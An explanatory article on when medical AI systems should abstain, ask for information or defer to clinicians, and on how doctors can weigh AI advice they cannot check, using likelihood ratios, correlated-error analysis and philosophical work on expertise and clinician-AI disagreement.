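# Second opinions and medical AI: when a system should defer, and how clinicians should weigh advice they cannot fully check

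## What a second opinion is, and what it means for a machine to seek one

A second opinion is a further judgement on a medical case, obtained from another person or system before a decision becomes final. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines the ordinary medical practice as a re-evaluation of the diagnosis or treatment by an independent doctor from the same field. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs that read scans or reason about symptoms now match or beat doctors on many diagnostic tests, but they still make mistakes. Designers therefore have to decide whether such a program should sometimes stop and get help, and clinicians have to decide how far to follow its advice, often with no way to check how the program reached it.

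Patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers all ask for second opinions, as Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review of 33 studies. A patient may want reassurance before an operation, while an insurer usually hopes to avoid paying for a needless one. Sometimes a fixed rule calls for a second look, even when no one has doubts about the case. Hospitals often require a second review of pathology slides and scans, and standard practice in Sweden's breast-screening programme is for two readers to examine each mammogram, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

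In two of the studies that Greenfield and colleagues collected, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% and 57% of cases and changed it in 13% and 15%. Across specialties, the share of patients who received a new diagnosis ranged from 2% to 60%, and it was about 10% in general internal medicine. These figures don't measure how often first opinions are wrong, because people who ask for another doctor tend to have a complaint that nobody has explained, and because a changed diagnosis is not necessarily a corrected one. None of the 33 studies had a control group. Second opinions can also lead to delay and extra tests, and they sometimes leave a patient more confused than before.

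The value of a second opinion depends largely on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each of two readers misses 20 cancers in every 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only 4 times in 100. If they miss the same 20, the second reader catches nothing the first missed. Mistakes that two advisers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they matter at least as much for machines as for people.

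### Two kinds of system, and how to read their error rates

A classifier takes a fixed kind of input, such as a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for a condition. Someone sets a threshold, and scores above it count as positive. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text and answers in free text. It can list several diagnoses, ask questions and give reasons, but its answer does not come with a single score to which a hospital can apply a threshold.

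Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. If 100 of 1,000 people with chest pain are having a heart attack, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them and misses 10. With 80% specificity, it clears 720 of the other 900 and wrongly flags 180. Only a third of the 270 people it flags are having a heart attack, a smaller share than many people expect when they see "90%". Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a classifier that screens for eye disease without a specialist reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

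Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If a system gives 50 patients an 80% chance of a disease, about 40 of them should have it. Calibration differs from accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 chest-pain patients are having a heart attack, a classifier that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Still, a system that seeks help when unsure needs good calibration, because if it reports 95% confidence on cases where it is right 70% of the time, it will keep cases it should hand over.

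### Four things a machine might do when unsure

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two hours of chest pain. Her heart tracing is inconclusive. A first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is borderline. An AI system with access to her record estimates a 60% chance of a heart attack, a 20% chance of acid reflux and a 10% chance of a tear in the wall of the aorta, with the rest spread over other causes. Most of the danger comes from the possible tear, because doctors treat heart attacks with drugs that hinder clotting, and those drugs can kill a patient whose aorta has torn.

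The system could abstain, which means declining to answer because it is too unsure. The doctor then sees no recommendation and proceeds without one. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that estimates of uncertainty would let medical models abstain automatically or semi-automatically on doubtful cases. A system that abstains on every hard case will be very accurate on the rest, but it will offer no help on the cases where the doctor most wants it.

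It could instead ask for more information, such as whether the pain runs through to the back, whether blood pressure differs between the two arms, or what a second troponin test shows some hours later. Google's conversational system AMIE works partly this way. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and of gaps in its information about the patient, and generates its next question from them. This is not strictly a second opinion, since no second judge is involved, but it addresses a kind of doubt that extra judges cannot remove. For example, if the troponin has not had time to rise, consulting more cardiologists will do little to reduce the uncertainty.

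In a cross-check, another system examines the first system's answer before anyone uses it. Here a second model would read the record alongside the verdict "heart attack" and might object that nobody has ruled out a torn aorta. This is quick and cheap, but it is less useful when the two systems tend to miss the same cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports results for Doctorina, a clinical AI system, and Kimi, a general language model, on the same 150 primary-care cases. Doctorina's first choice missed the reference diagnosis in 27 cases and Kimi's in 32. If the misses had been independent, both systems would have missed in about 6 cases, but the published counts imply that both missed in 15. Some of that excess probably comes from cases that are hard for anybody or have a doubtful reference diagnosis. Whatever the cause, a hospital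 that took the absence of an objection as a sign of safety would be misled.

Finally, the system could defer, handing the decision to a human. The woman's case would go to the cardiologist on call. Deferral resembles abstention, but a particular person receives the case, so the designer has to know that this person is available and likely to do better on it than the system. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* describes a small working example from sleep medicine. A program labeled the stages of a night's sleep and highlighted the stretches where its probabilities were most evenly spread across the possible stages, so that an expert could review those and leave the rest.

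### The reverse arrangement: the machine as second opinion

In all four of these, the system gives its opinion first. In the reverse arrangement, which is already common, a doctor forms a view and the AI comments on it. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, a study by the publisher Elsevier found that 20% of clinicians were consulting language models for second opinions in 2025. But the general-practice trainees in Germany interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* still preferred to talk to an experienced colleague when they were very unsure.

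A system that seeks help needs some working measure of its own unreliability. When the system is the adviser, the clinician has to judge when it is wrong, and can err in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) divides its effects into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the clinician ignores correct advice that would have helped.

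In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor working alone gets 70 right and a system gets 85 right. The system is right on 20 of the 30 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong on 5 of the 70 the doctor gets right. The doctor would get 85 right by always following the system, and 90 by following it only when it is right. If the doctor rejected all 5 bad corrections but accepted only 4 of the 20 good ones, the total would be 74.

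*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study published in *Science*, reports scores from an earlier experiment in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. OpenAI's GPT-4, working alone, had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%. There were only six cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the doctors who could consult GPT-4 seem to have relied on it too little.

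On a separate set of cases about treatment and next steps, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42% and doctors without it 34%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested that the doctors using GPT-4 may have been deferring to it without realising. That is possible, but two groups can reach the same average with quite different answers, so we would need to compare their answers case by case to tell.

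### Why a clinician may be unable to check the advice

One reason is that the computation is opaque. Holm and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a neural network can in principle trace every calculation from input to output, but that this explains nothing because the quantities involved don't correspond to anything in medical language. They cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned the good outcomes but not the reason for them. A clinician who saw only the words "low risk" could not have known this. Language models do offer reasons, but that can make matters worse. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a wrong answer becomes more dangerous the more fluent it is.

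The more ordinary obstacles to checking a system's advice are a lack of time and expertise. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her that its chest-pain system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of one condition and she treats the patient for it, but the patient turns out to have a much less likely condition for which that treatment is very risky. A specialist with an hour to spare might have caught the error, but she had neither the time nor the training. She may also have felt that overruling the system was like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

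In other cases, nobody can check the advice when it is given, because the correct answer becomes known only later. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues scored AMIE's diagnoses by reviewing each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. A cancer that a mammogram reader misses may surface a year or more later. More time on the day or a better-trained doctor would help with the junior doctor's problem, but much less with this one.

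### How good the adviser is at the end of 2026

In the best-known experiment of the Harvard-led study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues randomly selected 76 emergency-room patients at a Boston hospital and used their records from three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission. At each point, two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses from the text alone. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, o1 had the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians. By admission, the gap between o1 and the better physician had narrowed to 81.6% against 78.9%.

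The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so these figures are very noisy. The noise probably doesn't favour the machine, though, because the graders almost never guessed correctly which lists it wrote. Most of the study's other experiments used o1-preview, an early version of o1. On 143 notoriously difficult published cases, o1-preview's list contained the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time.

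*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only comparisons make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", and calls the conclusions of such studies scientifically invalid. The objection is strong against the claim that the model could run an emergency department. It seems weaker against the narrower claim about second opinions, since a colleague who gives one may also be working from the notes. The researchers who ran the experiment call it a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide who is urgent and what to do next, and often name the disease later. Xing complains that the study gives an average without analyzing which patients the model gets wrong, which is probably a more serious problem for a clinician who must weigh the advice.

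The model is also old by now. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and later systems have gone further:

- In April 2026 GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access on a benchmark of clinical tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.
- In June a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to health questions above answers that other physicians had written, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The model also failed less often to seek missing context or to refer someone for care.
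- In the September primary-care comparison, Doctorina's first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and the physicians' in 57.0%. Four general language models working alone scored between 66.7% and 78.7%.
- In October Microsoft's step-by-step diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 puzzling cases (Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026)).

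The difference between AMIE and doctors was smaller with live patients. AMIE interviewed 100 people before their clinic appointments, and its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Blinded evaluators rated its lists about as good as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit, so the diagnosis in the chart was not entirely independent of it.

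More accurate advice helps patients, but it makes the clinician's job of checking it harder. Suppose the system advising the doctor who gets 70 cases in 100 right improves from 85 to 95, so that it corrects 27 of her 30 mistakes and misleads her on only 2 of the other 70. She is then right in 2 of the 29 cases where only one of them is right, down from 5 of 25. If she overrules the system whenever she feels fairly sure, she will mostly be overruling correct advice. She will also see so few of its errors that she can hardly learn to recognize them.

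Her own skill may also slip. Eric Poon of Duke Health raised this worry about "deskilling" in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* Sánchez cites one before-and-after study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterward. With a single study of this design, some other change over the same period could explain the drop.

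Checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a torn aorta can still order the scan that confirms it or rules it out. When such a test exists and there is time to run it, she does not need to be as good a diagnostician as the system to check its advice. Otherwise, she has to weigh the advice against her own opinion, using whatever she knows about how often each is right.

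## How much weight to give advice whose reasoning cannot be checked

A clinician who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning can still weigh the answer by comparing how often the adviser gives it for patients who have the disease and for patients who don't. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 9 is strong evidence for the disease, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The ratio means the same thing for a blood test, a colleague's opinion or the output of a classifier that nobody understands.

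The calculation uses odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, because one patient in ten is sick and nine are not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the answer's likelihood ratio. This ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) for a positive answer, and (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity for a negative one. If several advisers err independently, the clinician multiplies by each adviser's ratio in turn.

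### A worked example

In this invented case, 10% of similar patients have the disease. The doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the AI has 90% for both. The doctor thinks the patient is healthy, but the AI flags the disease. The doctor's "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the AI's "yes" has one of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Together they double the odds of disease from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

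Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such patients, 1,000 are sick. The AI flags 900 of them, along with 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients. Of the flagged patients, the doctor clears 180 who are sick and 810 who are healthy. That makes 990 patients whom the AI flags and the doctor clears, and 180 of them have the disease.

Although the AI is more accurate than the doctor, it is wrong more than four times in five when it flags the disease and the doctor disagrees. The flag alone would put the probability of disease at 50%, and the doctor's opinion lowers it to below 20%. If the disease affects only 1 patient in 100, the same two opinions leave a probability of 2%, because nearly all the flags then fall on healthy people.

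The arithmetic needs both sensitivity and specificity, and a clinician often can't find them. Of the 168 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2024, fewer than one in five had complete public figures for both, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Both are harder to measure for language models, because a free-text answer has no fixed threshold. Someone would have to count, for each disease, how often the model names it in patients who have it and in patients who don't.

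### Whom to ask for a third opinion

A probability of 18% is uncomfortable, so the doctor might want someone else to look at the case. The rule of disagreement, a proposal that hospitals consult a second human doctor whenever the AI and the doctor in charge disagree, would require it. Suppose first that the third reader is as good as the first doctor and errs independently of both earlier opinions. A "yes" from this reader raises the probability to 64%, and a "no" lowers it to 5%. (For the disease that affects 1 in 100, a "yes" would raise 2% only to 14%.)

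Now suppose the third reader is another model that shares many of the AI's errors. Among the patients the AI flagged, this model also flags 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, whatever the doctor thought. The two kinds of third reader compare as follows for the 990 disputed patients.

| Third reader's answer | Patients who get it | Of these, sick | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent doctor: yes | 225 | 144 | 64% |
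| Independent doctor: no | 765 | 36 | 5% |
| Model that shares the AI's errors: yes | 567 | 162 | 29% |
| Model that shares the AI's errors: no | 423 | 18 | 4% |

The second model's agreement with the AI is weak evidence because it agrees with half of the AI's false alarms. Its disagreement is as informative as the doctor's because it rarely disagrees when the patient is sick. A hospital with a cheap second model could therefore reasonably use it to catch the AI's mistakes, but should not treat its agreement as confirmation.

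The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved the general point. Call the two advisers X and Y. The likelihood ratio of their joint "yes" is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y says yes | X says yes, disease) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, no disease).

Only this second factor reflects what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 for what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, who follows X only some of the time but equally often whether X is right or wrong. Neither agreement nor dissent from such an adviser is evidence about whether X is right. In the example, the factor is 0.8/0.1, or 8, for the independent doctor and 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for the model.

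Y can be useful as long as Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, even if Y is not fully independent. Y might form an opinion separately, like a radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the AI's output, or start from X's reasons and look seriously for what would defeat them. Two language models that read the same notes after training on much the same text are probably less independent, and Doctorina and Kimi missed the same cases more often than chance would predict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also warns that two models can agree on an answer that a specialist would reject.

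Human experts are not automatically independent of each other either. Goldman notes that experts in one field commonly take their views from the same third party. A second cardiologist who trained in the same department and hears the first one's opinion before looking at the tracing may add much less than one would expect from the 64%.

### The costs of treating and of waiting

Whether to treat a patient with an 18% probability of disease depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and C the harm to a patient who doesn't. Treating is the better choice when the probability of disease exceeds C/(B + C).

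If the treatment is an antibiotic and B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. At a probability of 18%, the doctor should treat, though a "no" from either kind of third reader would change that. If the treatment is an operation and B is only twice C, the threshold is 33% and she should hold off. Only the independent doctor's "yes" could change her mind, since the model's "yes" would raise the probability only to 29%. Consulting the model would then be a waste of time, however high its measured accuracy. If B is 49 times C, the threshold is 2% and she should treat at once, because no answer from either reader would bring the probability down that far.

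In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result without yet being justified in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately because delay could be dangerous. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and many of these babies will never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first.

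### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In the arithmetic above, everyone's error rates were given. In practice a clinician has to judge how reliable the adviser is, and Goldman asks how a person can do this without knowing the subject. He considers a novice who faces two experts who contradict each other, and who has no opinions she trusts enough to decide between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

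A clinician is usually somewhere between a novice and an expert. A cardiologist can test a chest-pain system against her own judgment, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. But if the system is better than she is, many of the answers she marks as wrong will be right. A junior doctor in the emergency department is closer to Goldman's novice.

**Arguments.** A novice can rarely check an expert's premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, which a good debater or a well-coached witness can also produce. A classifier gives no arguments, and a language model gives many that sound smooth whether or not they are right, so how well a model argues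 is weaker evidence than how well a person does. The clinician can still check the parts that need no special expertise. If the model's case for a torn aorta rests on a blood-pressure difference that nobody recorded, she can find that out in a minute.

The number of models that agree is nearly useless as evidence unless someone has measured how often they are wrong together. This follows from the proof about followers.

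For medical AI, the nearest thing to a medical licence is clearance by a regulator. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through a pathway in which the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). That product may itself have little evidence behind it. Clearance deserves some weight, but it doesn't give the clinician a likelihood ratio.

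Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Although an AI system has no career to protect, its maker has a financial interest in selling it. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025, and industry sponsored 32 of the 34. Only 3 measured outcomes such as death or serious illness as their main result. The FDA holds some unpublished safety data, so the full evidence may be better than this, but clinicians can't use that data.

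Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check it because many statements that only an expert can assess at first become easy for anyone to assess later. Hardly anybody can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a date in the next century, but people there on the day will only have to look up. Similarly, a biopsy result lets a clinician check an earlier diagnosis. An AI's track record is easier to establish than a human adviser's, because a hospital can run the AI on thousands of old cases whose answers are already in the files, a test few hospitals could give a new colleague.

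Judging advice by its outcomes fails when the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was right. If a surgeon follows an algorithm's advice to remove a tumor that would never have caused harm, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, argue that only randomized trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

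### A track record in place of an explanation

Some philosophers think that advice with a good enough track record needs no explanation. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) attributes to Alex London, and to Durán and Jongsma, the view that accuracy matters more than explainability. It describes their reasoning as a consistency argument, that medicine should judge AI by the evidence it asks of other interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for much of the twentieth century because a plausible theory implied that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials later showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

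Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism. Medical staff are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on computer simulations:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether the results survive changes to the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
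- the judgment of experts

They also argue against relying on explanation software. Suppose a second program shows which features of a mole led the first one to report melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program describes the first correctly, but the second program is opaque too.

This seems right about heat maps and similar displays, but it doesn't show that explanations never help. Even an incomplete explanation would have been useful if it had revealed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. Véliz and colleagues note that the pair say in one place that reliabilism does not require it and in another that it is necessary but not sufficient.

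Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends the later version of the view, on which a high score is not enough for reliability. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Durán argues that its makers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of facial traits. Reliability, for him, is a propensity to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, and the evidence for it includes sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other researchers as well as past accuracy. Good test results from a single data set would not meet this standard.

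Even when reliability is not in dispute, the doctor should not necessarily adopt the more reliable party's answer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes doing so as one way of applying reliabilism to disagreements. In the worked example, the doctor would have to accept the AI's "yes", although 82% of patients like this one are healthy. A track record justifies giving advice its proper weight, but the doctor's own opinion keeps some weight too, unless it rests only on what the AI has already used.

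### Whether the average holds for this patient

The main difficulty for the track-record view is that a record is an average over past patients, but the clinician is treating one patient. Hatherley points out that we can compare a doctor and a system across the whole population, the local community, a protected group or the people with one disease. The doctor may do better in some of these comparisons and worse in others, and there may be no obvious reason to rely on one comparison rather than another.

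A product's average accuracy can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest sensitivity a product could have in a group, given its overall sensitivity. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group makes up a share x of the patients, the minimum is 1 − (1 − S)/x. One chest X-ray product averaged 84% sensitivity across 27 studies, and about 47% of the patients were women, so its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero, because the product misses 16 of every 100 sick people and all 14 members of the group could be among them. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the product performs close to this badly. But of the 545 studies of commercial radiology AI they examined,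 only 77 gave both patient numbers and results for groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity, so in most cases nobody can rule out the worst case.

Real classifiers sometimes fail in this way. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that, among men with a high body-mass index, one image classifier had an accuracy of 89% and a specificity of 95%, but a sensitivity of 10%, give or take 10 points. The accuracy was high only because few of these men had the condition. With those figures, a negative answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so it gives a clinician almost no evidence that the patient is free of the condition. The classifier still ranked sick men above healthy ones fairly well, which suggests that a lower threshold for this group would catch some of the missed cases.

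Performance also varies between hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients, according to a study that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2 for an alert. Performance can differ because the patients are different or because the model itself is at fault. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates these causes by testing a model on the outside patients who most resemble those in its development data. At one hospital a marked gap in performance remained even then, so an unfamiliar mix of patients could not fully explain it. Equipment can also affect performance. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* describes a lung-nodule detector whose false positives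 ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the scanner's manufacturer.

An algorithm's advice can also become less reliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overdiagnose people from that neighborhood. The comparison with aspirin fails here because aspirin works the same way every year. Updating the system can correct the problem, but Hatherley notes that an updated system may give a different diagnosis for an identical patient, and that the newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. The doctor's experience of when to trust the old version may then mislead her about the new one.

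Demanding explanations wouldn't solve this problem, because an account of how a system reached its answer usually won't reveal its error rate in overweight men. Human doctors have the same problem, since hardly any of them know their own sensitivity in each group they treat. A better response is to move the likelihood ratio toward 1 when the patient differs from those in the record. If the AI in the worked example raises false alarms in 30% of healthy patients like this one, rather than 10%, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the probability after the disagreement is 7% instead of 18%.

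A hospital can measure the system's accuracy instead of guessing it by testing the system on its own patients, and repeating the test as they change. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can count as "fully validated". Testing is difficult because it requires many patients. By the method of Walston and colleagues, estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 people with the disease in each patient group. If a group makes up 14% of patients and 10% of them have the disease, the hospital needs records from about 10,000 patients. If only 1 in 100 of them has the disease, it needs about 100,000, and the manufacturer may well have changed the model by the time the hospital has collected them.

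## What should happen when the clinician and the machine disagree

Even a hospital that knows how reliable its doctors and its AI system are must decide what to do when they disagree. Medical ethicists have mostly given three answers: the doctor should follow the system, the doctor should be free to overrule it, or another doctor should give an opinion. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, apply all three to one hypothetical case and find each inadequate.

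In their case, a 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, but it is small and in a minor branch. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, so the drug is riskier than usual. Some studies suggest that clots this small don't always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

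PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worries about taking anticoagulants again after bad experiences with them.

### Following the machine

A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that the same reasoning applies to an AI system that outperforms the specialist. They are writing about future systems, which they assume will be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any human practitioner. In their view, doctors would be obliged to follow such a system, though other considerations could override this obligation, such as a patient's right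 to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

Most of Bjerring and Busch's article is about the drawbacks of deference. In one example, a cancer patient called Mary would prefer hormone treatment, but a network ranks the removal of both breasts far above it. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't tell her why hormone treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that deference conflicts with patient-centered medicine, in which doctor and patient deliberate on shared information, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

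Doctors already prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Bjerring and Busch argue that these drugs differ from opaque AI because a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in a drug's trials and how they fared, whereas a neural network may combine hundreds of variables in a way nobody can understand. This seems only partly right, because a hospital that tests a system on its own patients can tell them much the same about the system.

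Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens (2020) as defenders of deference, but Grote and Berens make a weaker claim. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, they write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", especially for a novice. They don't claim that the doctor must defer, and they stress that she has little basis for deciding without knowing how the algorithm reached its answer.

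The case for deference depends heavily on the assumption that the system is better informed. A doctor who has evidence of her own discards it when she defers, as in the earlier worked example. Bjerring and Busch cite a network for retinal disease that had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The difference shrank considerably when the specialists could also see patients' histories and clinical notes.

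Dr. Parker likewise has information that PE-TER lacks, since she can see how the patient is doing and has heard the worry about bleeding. Accuracy is also harder to define here, because she and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, and no later test will show which of them was right about what to do.

### Keeping the power to overrule

Most official guidance, including that of the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, gives a human the power to override the system. The main argument for this is that a doctor has to answer to the patient for what happens, and she can hardly do so for a decision she had no power to change. The philosopher Berman Chan goes further, arguing that using black-box algorithms at all would compromise proper patient care, which suggests that a doctor should reject any advice she can't verify.

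A doctor who can overrule an AI system still needs to know when to do so. Pozzi and colleagues complain that, under the guidance, humans should overrule AI "when necessary" but have to work out for themselves what that means. She could reject any advice she can't verify, which is at least a definite rule, but she would then reject a better system's good advice along with the bad. Durán and Jongsma would also deny that she needs to see how the system works internally to be justified in believing it.

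Pozzi and colleagues cite the crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, as a warning about overruling machines. A human overruled a computerized safety system, and five people were seriously hurt. The researchers note a lack of documented medical cases of this kind, which may be rare or may just go unrecorded.

The power to overrule can also be hard to use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and will be in trouble if the tool was right. Accepting the tool's answer is less work, but it may lead to a needless and possibly harmful procedure. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that a clinician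 in the loop is not a reliable failsafe.

If Dr. Parker simply overrules PE-TER, she gains nothing from consulting it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that its advice might instead lead her to reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

### Calling another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed the rule of disagreement. They start from the second opinions doctors already give each other, and sort them by whether the patient, the doctor or the type of case prompts them. The last type includes meetings where specialists from several fields discuss a tumor. They argue that in all three types, the second doctor owes the case as much care as the first and shares responsibility for the result.

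Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons. Because they are peers, the doctor in charge should become less confident and may not dismiss the other opinion without justification. When a machine disagrees with her, she also needs a justification for dismissing its opinion, but she has no way to provide one because the machine doesn't respond to reasons. If she adjusts its settings until the answer looks sensible, she is only confirming her own view. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation software solves this, since the doctor has to interpret what it shows using her own assumptions.

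The rule therefore brings in another doctor for these disagreements but requires nothing more when the machine agrees with the doctor in charge, which saves a second doctor's time. Kempt and Nagel want hospitals to use AI this widely because they expect it to match or outperform the average doctor at tasks such as detecting melanoma and early breast cancer. Otherwise, patients would get worse diagnoses merely because nobody had worked out a procedure for using it.

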